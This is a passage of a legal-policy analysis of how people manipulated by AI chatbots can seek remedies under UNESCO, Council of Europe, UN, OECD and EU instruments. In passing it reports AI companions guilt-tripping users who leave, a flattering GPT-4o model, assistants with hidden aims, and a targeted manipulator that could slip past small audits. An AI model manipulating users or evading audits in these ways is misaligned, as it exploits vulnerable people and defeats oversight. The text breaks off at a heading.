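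Two other paragraphs would make it harder for a company to blame its software. Under paragraph 35, states should ensure that it is always possible to attribute responsibility to a person or an existing legal entity, including in cases about remedies. Under paragraph 68, states should introduce liability rules where necessary and should not give AI systems legal personality. Japan commented during the negotiations that it was important to leave the question of legal personality open. Together, these paragraphs address manipulation that nobody intended, because someone would remain responsible for what the model had learned to do. However, whoever is responsible for a system would not necessarily be liable for every harm it causes, and states could still require proof of negligence.

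Paragraph 42 of the Recommendation attributes responsibility and liability to "AI actors" according to their role, and the Recommendation's definition of AI actors includes end-users. A company could therefore argue that a user who chose to keep chatting with its AI system shares responsibility for any harm she suffered.

The paragraphs that describe remedies in more detail address problems other than manipulation. Paragraph 29 calls for an effective remedy against discrimination and biased decisions by algorithms. Paragraph 38 says people should be able to learn the reasons for a decision that affects their rights and make their case to a member of staff who can correct it. Paragraph 113 calls for appeals when a platform removes content. The first two fit a loan applicant rejected by a bank's algorithm well, but not a manipulated user, because she made the decision herself.

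Some of the Recommendation's transparency provisions could help a user find evidence of manipulation. Under paragraph 51, states should have enforceable rules on access to information, including information of public interest that companies hold. Under paragraph 39, a serious threat to human rights may also require companies to share code or datasets. A broad law of this kind could give researchers or courts access to a company's tests of which replies keep people talking. Singapore objected that paragraph 39 doesn't specify who should receive the code or data, and warned of risks to privacy, intellectual property and cybersecurity.

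### How UNESCO follows up

Member states apply the Recommendation voluntarily, but UNESCO's constitution obliges them to report on what they have done about its recommendations, at times set by the General Conference. Governments write these reports about themselves. Under the Recommendation, governments should also involve vulnerable people when they monitor their policies, but taking part in this monitoring does not give those people a hearing in their own cases.

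UNESCO has developed two tools to help states. The first, the readiness assessment, examines a country's laws, society, education, economy and infrastructure to find gaps in how it governs AI. UNESCO (2025) reported that assessments were under way, though not necessarily completed, in more than 70 countries. Some results are public, including those in the UN Development Programme's *Bangladesh Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (November 2025).

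The findings that UNESCO highlights are about problems other than manipulation. In Chile, ministries struggled to coordinate the quality and governance of their data. In Senegal, farming and environmental tools trained on data from French-speaking cities worked badly in the countryside. In Kenya, 17% of the rural population had internet access, compared with 44% in the cities. UNESCO selected these examples for a UN commission on science and development, so they may not be representative of the full assessments. But the tool is designed to assess countries, not products, so even a thorough assessment could at most show that a country has no law against manipulation by chatbots, not whether a particular chatbot manipulates its users.

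The second tool, the ethical impact assessment, is better suited to finding manipulation because it examines individual AI systems. Under the Recommendation, developers should test systems that may threaten human rights before releasing them, in real-world conditions if necessary. For a companion app, testers could say goodbye to it a few hundred times, as De Freitas and colleagues did, and count how often it tries to make them feel guilty for leaving. However, the Recommendation calls for governments to create a procedure "particularly for public authorities", and most companion apps are private products. A project supported by the European Commission was piloting both tools in 18 countries in 2025.

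### Has it changed any laws?

UNESCO was helping more than 80 countries put its principles, apparently those on AI, into national law, according to a press release reproduced in Infomediu's *Ethics of neurotechnology*. iMOVE's *Implementation of UNESCO Recommendation on Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* describes a presentation by Colombia's national commission for UNESCO on how the country had built the Recommendation into its strategies and policies. These accounts suggest that governments use the Recommendation, but they don't identify a law that gives a manipulated person a legal claim.

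According to *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics*, a post on the law firm blog Inside Privacy, the Recommendation partly inspired the EU's AI Act, but the post gives no source for this. Such influence is unlikely for the Act's provisions on manipulation, because the European Commission proposed the Act, including a ban on some manipulative AI, in April 2021, seven months before UNESCO's members adopted the Recommendation. The experts' 2020 drafts of the Recommendation mentioned "undue influence" but not manipulation.

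### The 2025 recommendation on neurotechnology

UNESCO's members were less hesitant to give freedom of thought a prominent place in their recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, adopted in November 2025. Neurotechnology means devices and methods that measure or alter the nervous system, such as headbands that record brain activity. Like the AI recommendation, this text is non-binding (UN News, 2025). One of the draft's nine principles was "Autonomy and Freedom of Thought", according to *UNESCO Draft Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* (Feinholz, 2026).

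UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology says that states should prohibit the use of neural data in recommender systems for manipulative purposes and the use of neurotechnology for marketing during sleep, and should restrict the use of neural data for nudging, according to Inside Privacy. The AI Recommendation's paragraphs on manipulation do not use the word "prohibit". A 2026 brochure by the Canadian, German and British national commissions for UNESCO adds that states should guard against manipulation, especially by devices that exploit the brain's dopamine reward system, and protect children from compulsive use of "neurogaming or digital recreational platforms".

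A chatbot is not itself neurotechnology, but the text also covers other data that can reveal a person's mental state, and the brochure counts emotions as mental states. Nita Farahany, who would exclude emotions from the legal meaning of "thought", co-chaired the expert group that drafted the text. By protecting the data, the experts avoided having to define "thought".

A company that infers from a user's messages that she is lonely has also learned something about her mental state, so her chat history might count as protected data. But the brochure's examples are eye movements, heart rate and skin conductance, all measurements of the body. If the text covers only such measurements, then, oddly, States should restrict what a company may do if it detects a user's distress with a sensor, but not if she tells its chatbot about it. Yet the experiments on persuasion and farewells suggest that words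 are enough to influence people.

### Near-universal support without a complaints procedure

The best argument for the Recommendation is that so many governments agreed to it. A ministry that wants to regulate companion chatbots can cite a text its own government has endorsed, instead of arguing from scratch that manipulation and addiction are public concerns. Courts and regulators might also use such texts to interpret existing laws, as Inside Privacy suggests for the recommendation on neurotechnology.

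The Recommendation's voluntary status also helped keep its wording strong. Delegates considered more than 300 amendments to 108 paragraphs in over 40 hours of talks between the two formal sessions. When Russia and Iran wanted the paragraph on open data to refer to domestic legislation, a large majority refused, partly because the text was non-binding. Delegates made a similar argument against weakening the language on the role of business. A binding treaty might have had fewer members and more exceptions. However, governments accepted the strong wording partly because no court would enforce it.

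Applying the Recommendation is voluntary for UNESCO's members. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, therefore goes too far when it describes the Recommendation as committing all 194 current members to its principles. The United States, where OpenAI and Character.AI are based, wasn't a member in 2021 and attended the negotiations as an observer. It rejoined in 2023 and has given notice that it will leave at the end of December 2026.

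The Recommendation has no complaints procedure, but UNESCO has one that its Executive Board set up in 1978. Victims, or others with reliable knowledge, can complain to its Committee on Conventions and Recommendations that a state has violated human rights in UNESCO's fields, such as education, science, culture and information. The committee meets in private and tries to reach a friendly settlement with the government. A user can't bring a complaint against a company. She could perhaps argue that her state had failed to protect her freedom of thought, but the procedure was designed mainly for people such as persecuted teachers, writers and journalists.

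UNESCO could narrow this enforcement gap without a new treaty. For example, it could ask states to include in their reports how many people have complained about manipulation by AI systems, to which authority and with what result. That wouldn't compensate anyone, but it would reveal which countries have no authority that accepts such complaints.

| Question | The Recommendation | UNESCO's 1978 procedure |
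|---|---|---|
| Who can complain? | Nobody, unless their state creates a procedure | Victims of a human rights violation, or others with reliable knowledge of it |
| To whom? | The courts, authorities or company procedures that the state provides | The Committee on Conventions and Recommendations |
| What must they prove? | Whatever national law requires | That a state violated a human right in UNESCO's fields |
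| What can the body order? | Whatever national law allows | Nothing; it seeks a friendly settlement |
| What have complainants obtained? | No known result on manipulation by an AI system | No known result on manipulation by an AI system |

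## The Council of Europe's declaration and AI treaty

The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, addressed manipulation by algorithms more than two years before UNESCO's members adopted their Recommendation. Unlike UNESCO, it has a court, the European Court of Human Rights, where individuals can obtain binding judgments against states. Its texts on AI include a declaration from 2019, a treaty from 2024 that is not yet in force, and a voluntary method for assessing risks. A manipulated user cannot bring a case before the court under any of these texts, but may be able to bring one under the much older European Convention on Human Rights.

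### The declaration of 2019

The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers consists of the member states' foreign ministers, who usually act through deputies. Its *Declaration by the Committee of Ministers on the manipulative capabilities* (13 February 2019) warns that machine learning can influence emotions and thoughts as well as predict choices. It says that "fine grained, sub-conscious and personalised" persuasion may significantly affect people's "cognitive autonomy" and their right to form opinions and take independent decisions.

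The ministers also described how manipulation can arise without anyone planning it. Systems keep optimising within the parameters developers set, which inevitably puts some values ahead of others. A companion app whose training rewards longer conversations fits this description.

It is less clear which legal right the ministers had in mind. They refer to a right to form opinions and take decisions "independently of automated systems", but the European Convention on Human Rights contains no right in those words. Article 9 protects thought and article 10 protects opinions, while a right to make one's own decisions has to come from article 8, on private life. The ministers cite none of these articles.

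They encourage states to do five things:

- give the problem attention at senior level, because it often falls between the mandates of different authorities;
- consider protections for data that go beyond current privacy law;
- hold public debates on where permissible persuasion ends and unacceptable manipulation begins;
- ensure that effective legal guarantees exist against such manipulation;
- teach people how companies and political groups use their data.

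The ministers suggest that manipulation may be influence that is subliminal, exploits vulnerabilities or cognitive biases, "and/or" encroaches on the independence and authenticity of a person's decisions. Any one of these is enough, and none requires intent or harm. The gym's chatbot would count because it exploits the customer's shame. The cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level might count too. This is presumably why the ministers wanted a debate about where to draw the line before anyone wrote it into law, though the declaration is soft law and didn't oblige states to hold one.

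### Manipulation in the AI treaty

The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) was drafted with the declaration in mind, but it does not contain the word "manipulation". The closest provision is Article 7, which obliges each state to adopt or maintain measures to respect human dignity and individual autonomy in relation to AI. Article 5 also requires measures that seek to protect people's ability to form opinions freely, but only as part of protecting democratic processes.

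The link between autonomy and manipulation is in the explanatory report, which helps readers understand the treaty but is not an authoritative interpretation of it. The drafters thought it particularly appropriate to mention autonomy because AI systems are capable of "imitation and manipulation" (Council of Europe, 2024). The report also says that activities involving AI should not anthropomorphise systems in a way that interferes with human dignity. It gives no example, but an AI companion that claims to be hurt when its user leaves is a plausible one.

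Article 14 requires accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations that result from AI. States must ensure that people can complain to a competent authority. They must also ensure that, where appropriate, people affected by AI systems that could significantly affect human rights can get information about those systems. The drafters recognised that people may not know an AI system has affected them, which is the usual difficulty with covert influence. They also mention complaints by public interest organisations, which could help users who haven't noticed anything wrong.

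Three limits weaken article 14 for a manipulated user. States must provide remedies only "to the extent" that their other international obligations already require them, and the drafters did not intend to create new human rights. Each state also decides which systems affect rights significantly enough to trigger the duty to provide information. That information is mainly meant to help people contest decisions others made about them, which leaves the same gap as in UNESCO's Recommendation. A manipulated user would have to rely on the provision that the information should also let people contest the use of the system itself "where relevant and appropriate".

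Article 15 requires procedural safeguards where AI significantly affects human rights. States must also seek to ensure, as appropriate, that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and the explanatory report gives preventing manipulation and deception as a reason. Notice isn't needed where the use of AI is obvious from the context, so this provision, like UNESCO's similar paragraph, adds little for users of companion apps.

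The treaty does not ban manipulation. Article 16 only requires each state to assess whether it needs a ban or moratorium on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights.

### How states can cover private companies

The treaty's duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, including those that make companion chatbots, article 3 lets each state either apply the treaty's principles and obligations or address the risks through "other appropriate measures". The state must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies the treaty, and can change it later.

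According to the explanatory report, the other measures don't have to include new legislation and can be voluntary. Japan, for example, could ratify the treaty and declare that it addresses private-sector risks through its AI Guidelines for Business. Even after ratification, a user in Japan would still have no right to an answer from the company whose AI system she used.

Critics therefore say that the choice deprives the treaty of much of its force. Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, who took part in the negotiations, called the lighter scrutiny of private companies a disappointing double standard. The criticism is particularly strong for manipulation, because companies own most of the systems that people confide in. Article 3 still requires a state to genuinely address the risks, and the state can't use the choice to escape its existing human rights obligations.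 The flexibility may also have made the treaty acceptable to governments that regulate AI very differently. But if a state chooses voluntary measures, the treaty gives an injured user no definite obligation to enforce against a company.

The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists three declarations on this choice so far, and none from the United States, the United Kingdom or Japan. Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private companies. Ukraine has chosen other appropriate measures, without specifying them. The EU will apply the principles and obligations through its AI Act, so what users there gain from the treaty depends largely on that law.

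### Who has signed and ratified

By late October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed the treaty, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. The EU, the United States and the United Kingdom signed on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature, and Japan signed on 11 February 2025. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026, at a meeting of the Committee of Ministers in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026).

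The treaty is therefore not in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe, followed by a waiting period of just over three months. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member state. Even if four eligible states ratified in December 2026, the treaty would not take effect until 1 April 2027. The Council of Europe's website already lists the EU as a party, but the EU's obligations will begin only when the treaty enters into force.

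Once the treaty is in force, each party must have an independent body to oversee compliance, and must report to a conference of the parties within two years. The conference consists of government representatives. It can make recommendations and help states settle disputes, but it has no procedure for individual complaints.

### How HUDERIA would rate a manipulation risk

HUDERIA is a method for assessing how an AI system could affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) sets out four stages: analysing the system's context, consulting the people it may affect, assessing the risks, and planning how to reduce them. Users can adapt or reorder these stages. HUDERIA is voluntary, and states that join the treaty may use other methods. The publication says the Committee of Ministers "approved" the model, the part that contains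 the checklists, but the decision in the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Model* (2026) says only that the ministers' deputies "took note" of it.

The checklists include "behavioural manipulation" among the risks to privacy. Under freedom of thought, they mention the manipulation of beliefs and include three of the elements Shaheed proposed, among them protection from impermissible alteration of thought. On children, they warn that dark patterns can manipulate young users and that targeted content can exploit their vulnerabilities for profit.

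One question is whether a system is "designed for" profiling or behavioural steering. A company whose app learned by itself to use guilt could truthfully answer no. The company would have to find the problem through other questions, such as whether children are likely to use the app or whether anyone monitors how its behaviour changes.

Assessors then consider four variables for each possible harm. The ratings below are invented examples for the companion app that uses guilt on the susceptible 2% of its users, on a scale from 1 (low concern) to 4 (high concern).

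| Variable | Meaning | The companion app | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | How serious the harm is | Isolation and lost sleep, possibly worse for someone in crisis | 4 |
| Scope | How many people it affects, and for how long | 2% of users, over several months | 1 |
| Reversibility | How far people can return to their earlier situation | Sleep may recover quickly, but friendships may not | 3 |
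| Probability | How likely the harm is | Unknown, because the company has never tested for it | 2 |

HUDERIA has no fixed formula for combining these variables. A company that takes the average gets (4 + 1 + 3 + 2) ÷ 4 = 2.5, a medium risk. A company that uses the highest rating gets 4, a high risk. The scope rating depends on whom the assessor counts. HUDERIA recommends looking at how much of a vulnerable group a system affects, and this system affects every susceptible user. Raising scope from 1 to 4 for that reason raises the average to 3.25.

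This freedom makes the method usable for everything from surgical robots to chatbots, but it also lets a company choose the formula that suits it. The low rating for probability is a particular problem because a company could benefit from not having looked for harm. HUDERIA partly guards against this by treating inadequate testing and monitoring as risk factors.

Under HUDERIA, a plan to reduce risks should first try to avoid the harm, then reduce it, then restore people to their earlier situation and, last, compensate them. Before release, the company could stop rewarding long conversations, or it could later remove the guilt-tripping messages and contact the users who received them. HUDERIA also suggests setting up access to remedies "where appropriate", but gives users no right to a remedy. An honest assessment might be more useful to an injured user as evidence of what the company knew.

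### Taking a state to the European Court of Human Rights

A user in a member state may already have a claim under the European Convention on Human Rights. Suppose she sues a company whose companion app isolated her over several months, and she loses in the highest court because national law doesn't recognise this kind of harm. She then has four months to apply to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. Her application must be against the state, since the Court can't hear complaints against companies. The Court also usually rejects complaints about minor losses, so it would probably reject one from the gym's customer.

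She would have to rely on positive obligations, the European Convention's counterpart to the Covenant's duty to protect. Article 8 is the most promising basis because the Court interprets private life to include psychological integrity. In *K.U. v. Finland* (2008), someone had posted a sexual advertisement on a dating site in the name of a 12-year-old boy. Finnish confidentiality law prevented the police from making the internet provider identify who had posted it. The Court found that Finland had violated article 8 by failing to provide a legal framework that protected the boy, and awarded him €3,000.

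By analogy, the user could argue that her state needed a law that let courts hold companies responsible for unintended manipulation. She could also argue that the state had to give her a way to obtain the company's test records, because she can't prove what the app did to her without them, just as the boy couldn't pursue someone he couldn't identify. The argument would be stronger if the user were a child, or if the regulator had known about the app and done nothing.

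The state would reply that she is an adult who chose to use the app, and that governments need room to balance users' protection against freedom of expression and business interests. The Court often accepts this kind of argument. In *Hatton v. the United Kingdom* (2003), people living near Heathrow Airport complained that night flights disturbed their sleep. The Court found no violation of article 8, because the government had reasonably weighed the residents' interests against the economic benefits.

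The closest cases under article 9, on freedom of thought, concern religious conversion. In *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993), the Court distinguished bearing witness to one's faith from improper proselytism, which can include improper pressure on people in distress or need. In *Larissis v. Greece* (1998), it accepted that Greece could punish air force officers for trying to convert airmen under their command, who might find it hard to end the conversation, but not for approaching civilians.

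The *Larissis* judgment supports the idea that persuasion can become improper when one side has power over the other. A lonely user who depends on a chatbot may also find it hard to leave, although she is under no one's orders. But the Court decided only that a state *may* punish such pressure, and she would need a ruling that a state *must* protect people from it.

Article 13 requires an effective national remedy for anyone with an arguable claim that the state has violated another Convention right. The Heathrow residents in *Hatton* won on this point because the British courts could not properly consider whether the night flights unjustifiably limited their right to private life. A user could complain that no national court had examined the substance of her claim. However, article 13 doesn't guarantee a way to challenge a statute, so it would help her less if parliament had deliberately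 excluded such claims. She might also win but receive no compensation. The Heathrow residents received their legal costs but no damages, because the Court considered its finding of a violation sufficient.

No known judgment requires a state to protect someone from manipulation by a company, with or without AI. *K.U.* supports the duty to protect and *Larissis* supports the idea of improper influence, but the Court would have to combine them to require this.

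The AI treaty could encourage the Court to do so. An academic article, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the treaty's principles, including individual autonomy, can serve as interpretative tools for developing human rights standards. The Court may not have to wait for more ratifications, because in *Demir and Baykara v. Turkey* (2008), a case about trade unions, it took account of treaty provisions that Turkey had not accepted. However, the treaty is vague about private companies, which would weaken the argument for relying on it, since a state could point out that the drafters allowed voluntary measures.

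If the user won, the judgment would bind the state, and the Committee of Ministers would supervise how the state carried it out. The Committee would then have to decide whether the state had provided the kind of legal guarantee it recommended in 2019.

The table leaves out the declaration and HUDERIA, which give nobody a right to complain.

| Question | AI treaty, once in force | European Convention on Human Rights |
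|---|---|---|
| Who can complain? | People whose rights an AI system has affected, as national law provides | A victim who has used the effective remedies at home |
| To whom? | A competent national authority; no international body hears individuals | The European Court of Human Rights |
| What must they prove? | A human rights violation resulting from AI, as national law defines it | That the state failed to protect a Convention right or provide an effective remedy |
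| What can the body order? | Whatever national law allows | Compensation from the state and, in some cases, changes to its law; nothing against the company |
| What have complainants obtained? | Nothing, as the treaty is not in force | No known judgment on manipulation by an AI system |

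## Complaints to companies and to OECD contact points

A case in Strasbourg takes years and must be against a state. Two soft-law texts address companies directly and offer cheaper procedures. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, a user can complain to the company itself. Under the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, she can complain to a government office that offers to mediate.

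### Remedy in the UN Guiding Principles

The Guiding Principles have three "pillars": the state's duty to protect people from abuses by companies, companies' responsibility to respect human rights, and access to remedy. Under the third pillar, states should provide both courts and non-judicial bodies such as ombudsmen and mediation services, and companies should set up or join grievance procedures. According to the official commentary, which Shift's *Pillar 3* reproduces, courts can't deal with every alleged abuse, and claimants don't always need or prefer to go to court. The gym's customer, who has lost a month's fee, is a good example of such a claimant.

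A company's responsibility to provide a remedy depends on its part in the harm. Under Principle 22, which the United Nations quotes in a 2017 report on effective remedies, a company that has caused or contributed to harm should provide a remedy or cooperate in one. A company whose products are merely linked to the harm has no such responsibility. *Access to remedy and the technology sector*, from the UN human rights office's B-Tech project, applies this distinction to technology companies. The gym caused the harm to its customer by running the chatbot. The developer of the underlying model may have contributed if it knew that the model exploited shame and did nothing about it. Intent doesn't matter, so a companion app's owner would owe a remedy even for tactics that its model learned by itself.

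OHCHR B-Tech's *Designing and implementing effective company-based grievance mechanisms* (2021) describes companies' own grievance procedures as often the quickest and most efficient route to a remedy. But OHCHR, the United Nations human rights office, had reported in 2020 that few non-state procedures were working as the Guiding Principles intended.

### Eight criteria for a complaints procedure

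Principle 31 lists eight criteria, which OHCHR (2021) calls a benchmark for designing, assessing and revising non-judicial procedures. Chatbot companies offer report buttons, support desks, appeals and refunds, but these meet few of the criteria when the complaint is about manipulation.

A complaints procedure should first be *legitimate*. In the wording that Ipieca (an oil and gas industry association) reproduces, this means that its intended users trust it and that someone is accountable for its fair conduct. A support desk works for the company that profits from the practice users are complaining about. Meta has an outside Oversight Board for some content decisions, but no chatbot company appears to have an equivalent for manipulation.

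The procedure should also be *accessible*. A thumbs-down button under every reply is very accessible, but it only records a rating, and the user gets no answer. OpenAI has used such ratings as a training reward, which can reinforce flattery because users who enjoy it will press thumbs-up.

In a *predictable* complaints process, people know the steps, how long each is likely to take and the possible outcomes. No big chatbot company appears to publish a timetable for complaints about how its chatbot influenced someone. Appeals are mostly for users whose accounts or content the company has blocked, and even those can be poor. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta's appeals didn't seem to let users add explanations or evidence, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta and TikTok found in breach of Digital Services Act*. PPC Land's *EU finds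 TikTok and Meta in breach of Digital Services Act* reports that the Commission also found apparent dark patterns, which can manipulate people out of complaining, in Meta's tools for reporting illegal content.

An *equitable* procedure gives complainants reasonable access to information and advice. A ChatGPT user can export her conversations, but only the company knows which versions it tested and what it found. A *transparent* procedure keeps complainants informed and gives outsiders enough information about its results to judge it. No major developer appears to publish how many complaints about manipulation it receives.

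Outcomes should be *rights-compatible*, meaning that they accord with international human rights. The usual outcome is a refund. In 2025, OpenAI's help pages offered one to customers in the EU, the UK and Turkey who cancelled within 14 days of buying a subscription. A refund would be fair for the gym's customer but not for someone whom a companion app has isolated for months. OpenAI's 2025 terms for customers outside Europe capped its liability at $100 or the last 12 months' payments, whichever was higher, where the law allowed. The 2017 United Nations report points out that the Guiding Principles explain what makes a procedure effective but not what makes a remedy effective.

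Companies' handling of complaints does better as *a source of continuous learning*. After users complained publicly about the flattering version of GPT-4o, OpenAI began withdrawing it within days, which protected far more people than a refund would have. But the complaints that reach a company are a biased sample, and a company that learned only from them would miss tactics that few users mind, such as a chatbot responding to a goodbye by hinting that it has one more thing to say.

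The last criterion is *engagement and dialogue*, which includes consulting users about the procedure's design. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI asks the public where they disagree with its rules for its models. This consultation covers how models should behave, but not how to handle complaints about their behavior.

### What developers promise about manipulation

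Those rules are in the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision organised around five values. One is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

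The Spec also contains "red lines". In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) promised not to let anyone use its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation" or for undermining human autonomy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two editions and found the red lines unchanged. A new passage warns against both models that optimise for immediate approval and models that privately decide what someone "really" wants. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published by OpenAI in March 2026, says that the company intends to optimise for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the product that doesn't benefit them.

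These promises leave gaps for customers of other businesses that use OpenAI's model. The 2025 edition bars the model from pursuing revenue for OpenAI or other providers of language models, but this rule doesn't cover other businesses, such as a gym. A business could also explicitly override the default rule against lying. In one of the Spec's examples, a business tells its chatbot, "Fred", to hide that it runs on GPT-4, and the approved reply to a user who asks is that Fred isn't sure. The user may therefore be unable to find out whose code applies to the chatbot. OpenAI notes that misleading people may violate its usage policies and that it may act against the business's account, but this gives the user no remedy. Mowshowitz found the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged in 2026.

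Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which the company uses to train its Claude models. Under it, Claude should not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's reason, and should appeal to emotions only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. Influence that Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing is a warning sign, which resembles Susser and colleagues' idea of covertness. Businesses may not use Claude against their own users, for example by creating false urgency. A gym's chatbot that exploited a customer's shame would break these rules. But the rules cover only Anthropic's general-access models, and they are instructions for a model that include no procedure for users who think Claude has broken them.

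Models also do not always follow the rules their developers publish. OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and the update that made its model flatter users broke a rule the Spec already contained. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 published rules and found compliance gaps of up to 20%.

An injured user can still use the codes as evidence, since a company that has promised not to manipulate people can hardly argue that nobody expected it to check for manipulation. She can quote them in a complaint, and a consumer authority might treat a broken promise as misleading. But the codes give her no enforceable claim, and the company can rewrite them whenever it likes.

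### Victims who do not know

All these procedures start with a complaint, but a manipulated person may not know that she has anything to complain about. Manipulation can be harder to notice than a defective product, because someone whom a chatbot has steered into a bad decision may remember the conversation as helpful.

In the emotional scenarios of the trial of assistants with a hidden aim, the manipulative assistant led to about 295 more harmful choices per 1,000 than the neutral one, and fewer than 10% of participants mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. If the people who made those extra choices were as likely to notice as everyone else, fewer than 30 of the 295 would have noticed a reason to complain. A company that received only a few complaints could therefore sincerely conclude that the problem was small.

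Logs can help if someone other than the victim examines them. A company could search its records for cases where its chatbot answered a goodbye with a guilt trip, then write to the affected users, as carmakers do in a recall. This would require searching very private conversations. In *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, Prégent and Grinbaum (2026) use audit logs as an example of how improving accountability can create privacy risks. The training materials they describe include a measure to address manipulative practices through corrections, redesign or restrictions on use. Such steps would protect future users, but past victims would not learn of the manipulation unless the company also told them.

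Audits can detect manipulation without a victim. De Freitas and colleagues found manipulative farewells by having a model play the user. But a system that targets only 2% of users, like the one Williams and colleagues trained, could pass such an audit if the testers played only confident, independent people. Even if each conversation had a 2% chance of including a susceptible user, an audit of 30 conversations would include none 55% of the time (0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55), and an audit of 200 would include none about 2% of the time. It is more efficient to play vulnerable users on purpose.

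An organisation can complain on behalf of people who haven't noticed anything. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, did this over financial scams on Meta, TikTok and Google. BEUC and 13 consumer groups gathered evidence in 13 countries between December 2025 and March 2026, then complained to the European Commission and national authorities in May. The same method would work for guilt trips. Under article 86 of the EU's Digital Services Act, users can also authorise an organisation to complain to a platform for them. GFF, a German civil rights group, argues that platforms must give such organisations more than an email address and let them settle any doubts about their standing in advance. However, users must know enough to authorise an organisation, and it is unclear whether article 86 covers every companion app.

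OHCHR B-Tech (2021) describes a "remedy ecosystem" that suits this problem. Remedies depend on many actors, with the state as the ultimate guarantor, so a victim doesn't have to discover, prove and pursue everything alone. But somebody has to pay for the audits, and neither the Guiding Principles nor the developers' codes oblige anyone to.

### Japan's shared platform, JaCER

Companies can also delegate part of their complaint handling to an outside body. The Japan Center for Engagement and Remedy on Business and Human Rights (JaCER) runs a shared platform where people can file complaints about its member companies. It opened in October 2022 with 13 members and accepts complaints in English and Japanese, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Japan Center for Engagement and Remedy on Business and Human Rights*. Kuramoto and Takahashi (2025), two Tokyo lawyers, describe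 it as a collective platform for companies' grievance procedures.

JaCER is more independent than a support desk and more open about its work. In February 2023 it published its first list of grievances, including one from a worker at a Japanese company's operation in China (The Japan Times, 2023). But it can only support a settlement, and only with companies that have joined. The newspaper names Mitsubishi Electric, Toshiba, Yamaha and Kirin among the members, and says concern about supply chains led to the platform's creation. A chatbot user could complain to JaCER if the company behind her app were a member, though no complaint about manipulation by AI appears to have reached it.

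### How an OECD complaint proceeds

The OECD Guidelines are recommendations from about 50 governments to multinational companies that operate in or from their countries, whether or not those companies have signed up to anything. Companies don't have to follow them, but each government must set up a National Contact Point to handle complaints. Since 2023, the chapter on consumers has included a recommendation that companies not use practices that subvert consumer choice in ways that harm consumers or competition. This recommendation fits manipulation better than most soft law does because it doesn't require intent, though it does require harm.

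Suppose a British consumer group audits an American companion app and finds guilt trips in a third of the app's goodbye messages. The group can complain to the UK's contact point because the problem arose in Britain.

1. In the initial assessment, which should take about three months, the contact point checks whether the group has a real interest, whether it has supported its claims with evidence and whether the Guidelines cover them. It doesn't decide who is right.
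2. If it accepts the complaint, it offers confidential mediation. The company might agree to remove the tactic or compensate users, but it can also refuse to take part.
3. The contact point publishes a final statement, which reports any agreement or makes recommendations. Some contact points, including the UK's, may also state whether the company followed the Guidelines. The American one does not.

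The group needs neither a lawyer nor a named victim, which makes this procedure unusually suitable for complaints about covert influence. It could also help users in Japan, where the economy ministry co-wrote the AI Guidelines for Business and helps to run the country's contact point. The guidelines give users no right to complain, but a user could take a complaint to the contact point if the company is multinational.

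Complaints to OECD contact points have had modest results. OECD Watch, a network of campaign groups, reviewed 250 complaints from communities and organisations in 2015 and found that 14% had led to some remedy. In 2013, Privacy International and other groups complained to the UK's contact point that Gamma International had sold spyware that Bahrain used against activists. Two years later, the contact point criticised the company's human rights policies but couldn't confirm the sale, and the activists received no compensation.

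In the closest case on platform design, groups of young Rohingya refugees complained in 2021 that Facebook's algorithms had spread hatred against their people in Myanmar. They asked Facebook's owner, Meta, to fund education in their camps. Amnesty International reported in 2022 that the American contact point was considering the complaint. There appears to be no report of a settlement, and no known complaint to a contact point about manipulation by a chatbot.

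| Question | Company's own procedure | JaCER | OECD contact point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can complain? | Users, and sometimes organisations they authorise | People with a human rights grievance about a member company | Anyone with a genuine interest, including organisations |
| To whom? | The company's support desk | JaCER, which works with the company | The contact point, usually where the problem arose |
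| What must they prove? | Whatever the company asks for | No formal standard of proof; the complaint must concern human rights | A supported claim that a multinational did not follow the Guidelines |
| What can the body order? | Nothing; the company decides whether to give a refund or change its product | Nothing; it supports a settlement | Nothing; it mediates and makes recommendations |
| What have complainants obtained? | The withdrawal of a flattering model; no known compensation for manipulation | No known result on manipulation by an AI system | No known result on manipulation by an AI system |

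## The European Union's ban on manipulative AI

Complaints to companies or OECD contact points can't lead to a binding order against a company, but a public authority in the European Union can issue one. Article 5 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) has prohibited two kinds of manipulative AI since 2 February 2025, and a large company that breaks the ban can be fined up to 7% of its worldwide turnover. However, the ban covers only manipulation that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The Act also gives injured users no right to compensation, so they must seek it under consumer law or product liability law.

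### The elements of the ban

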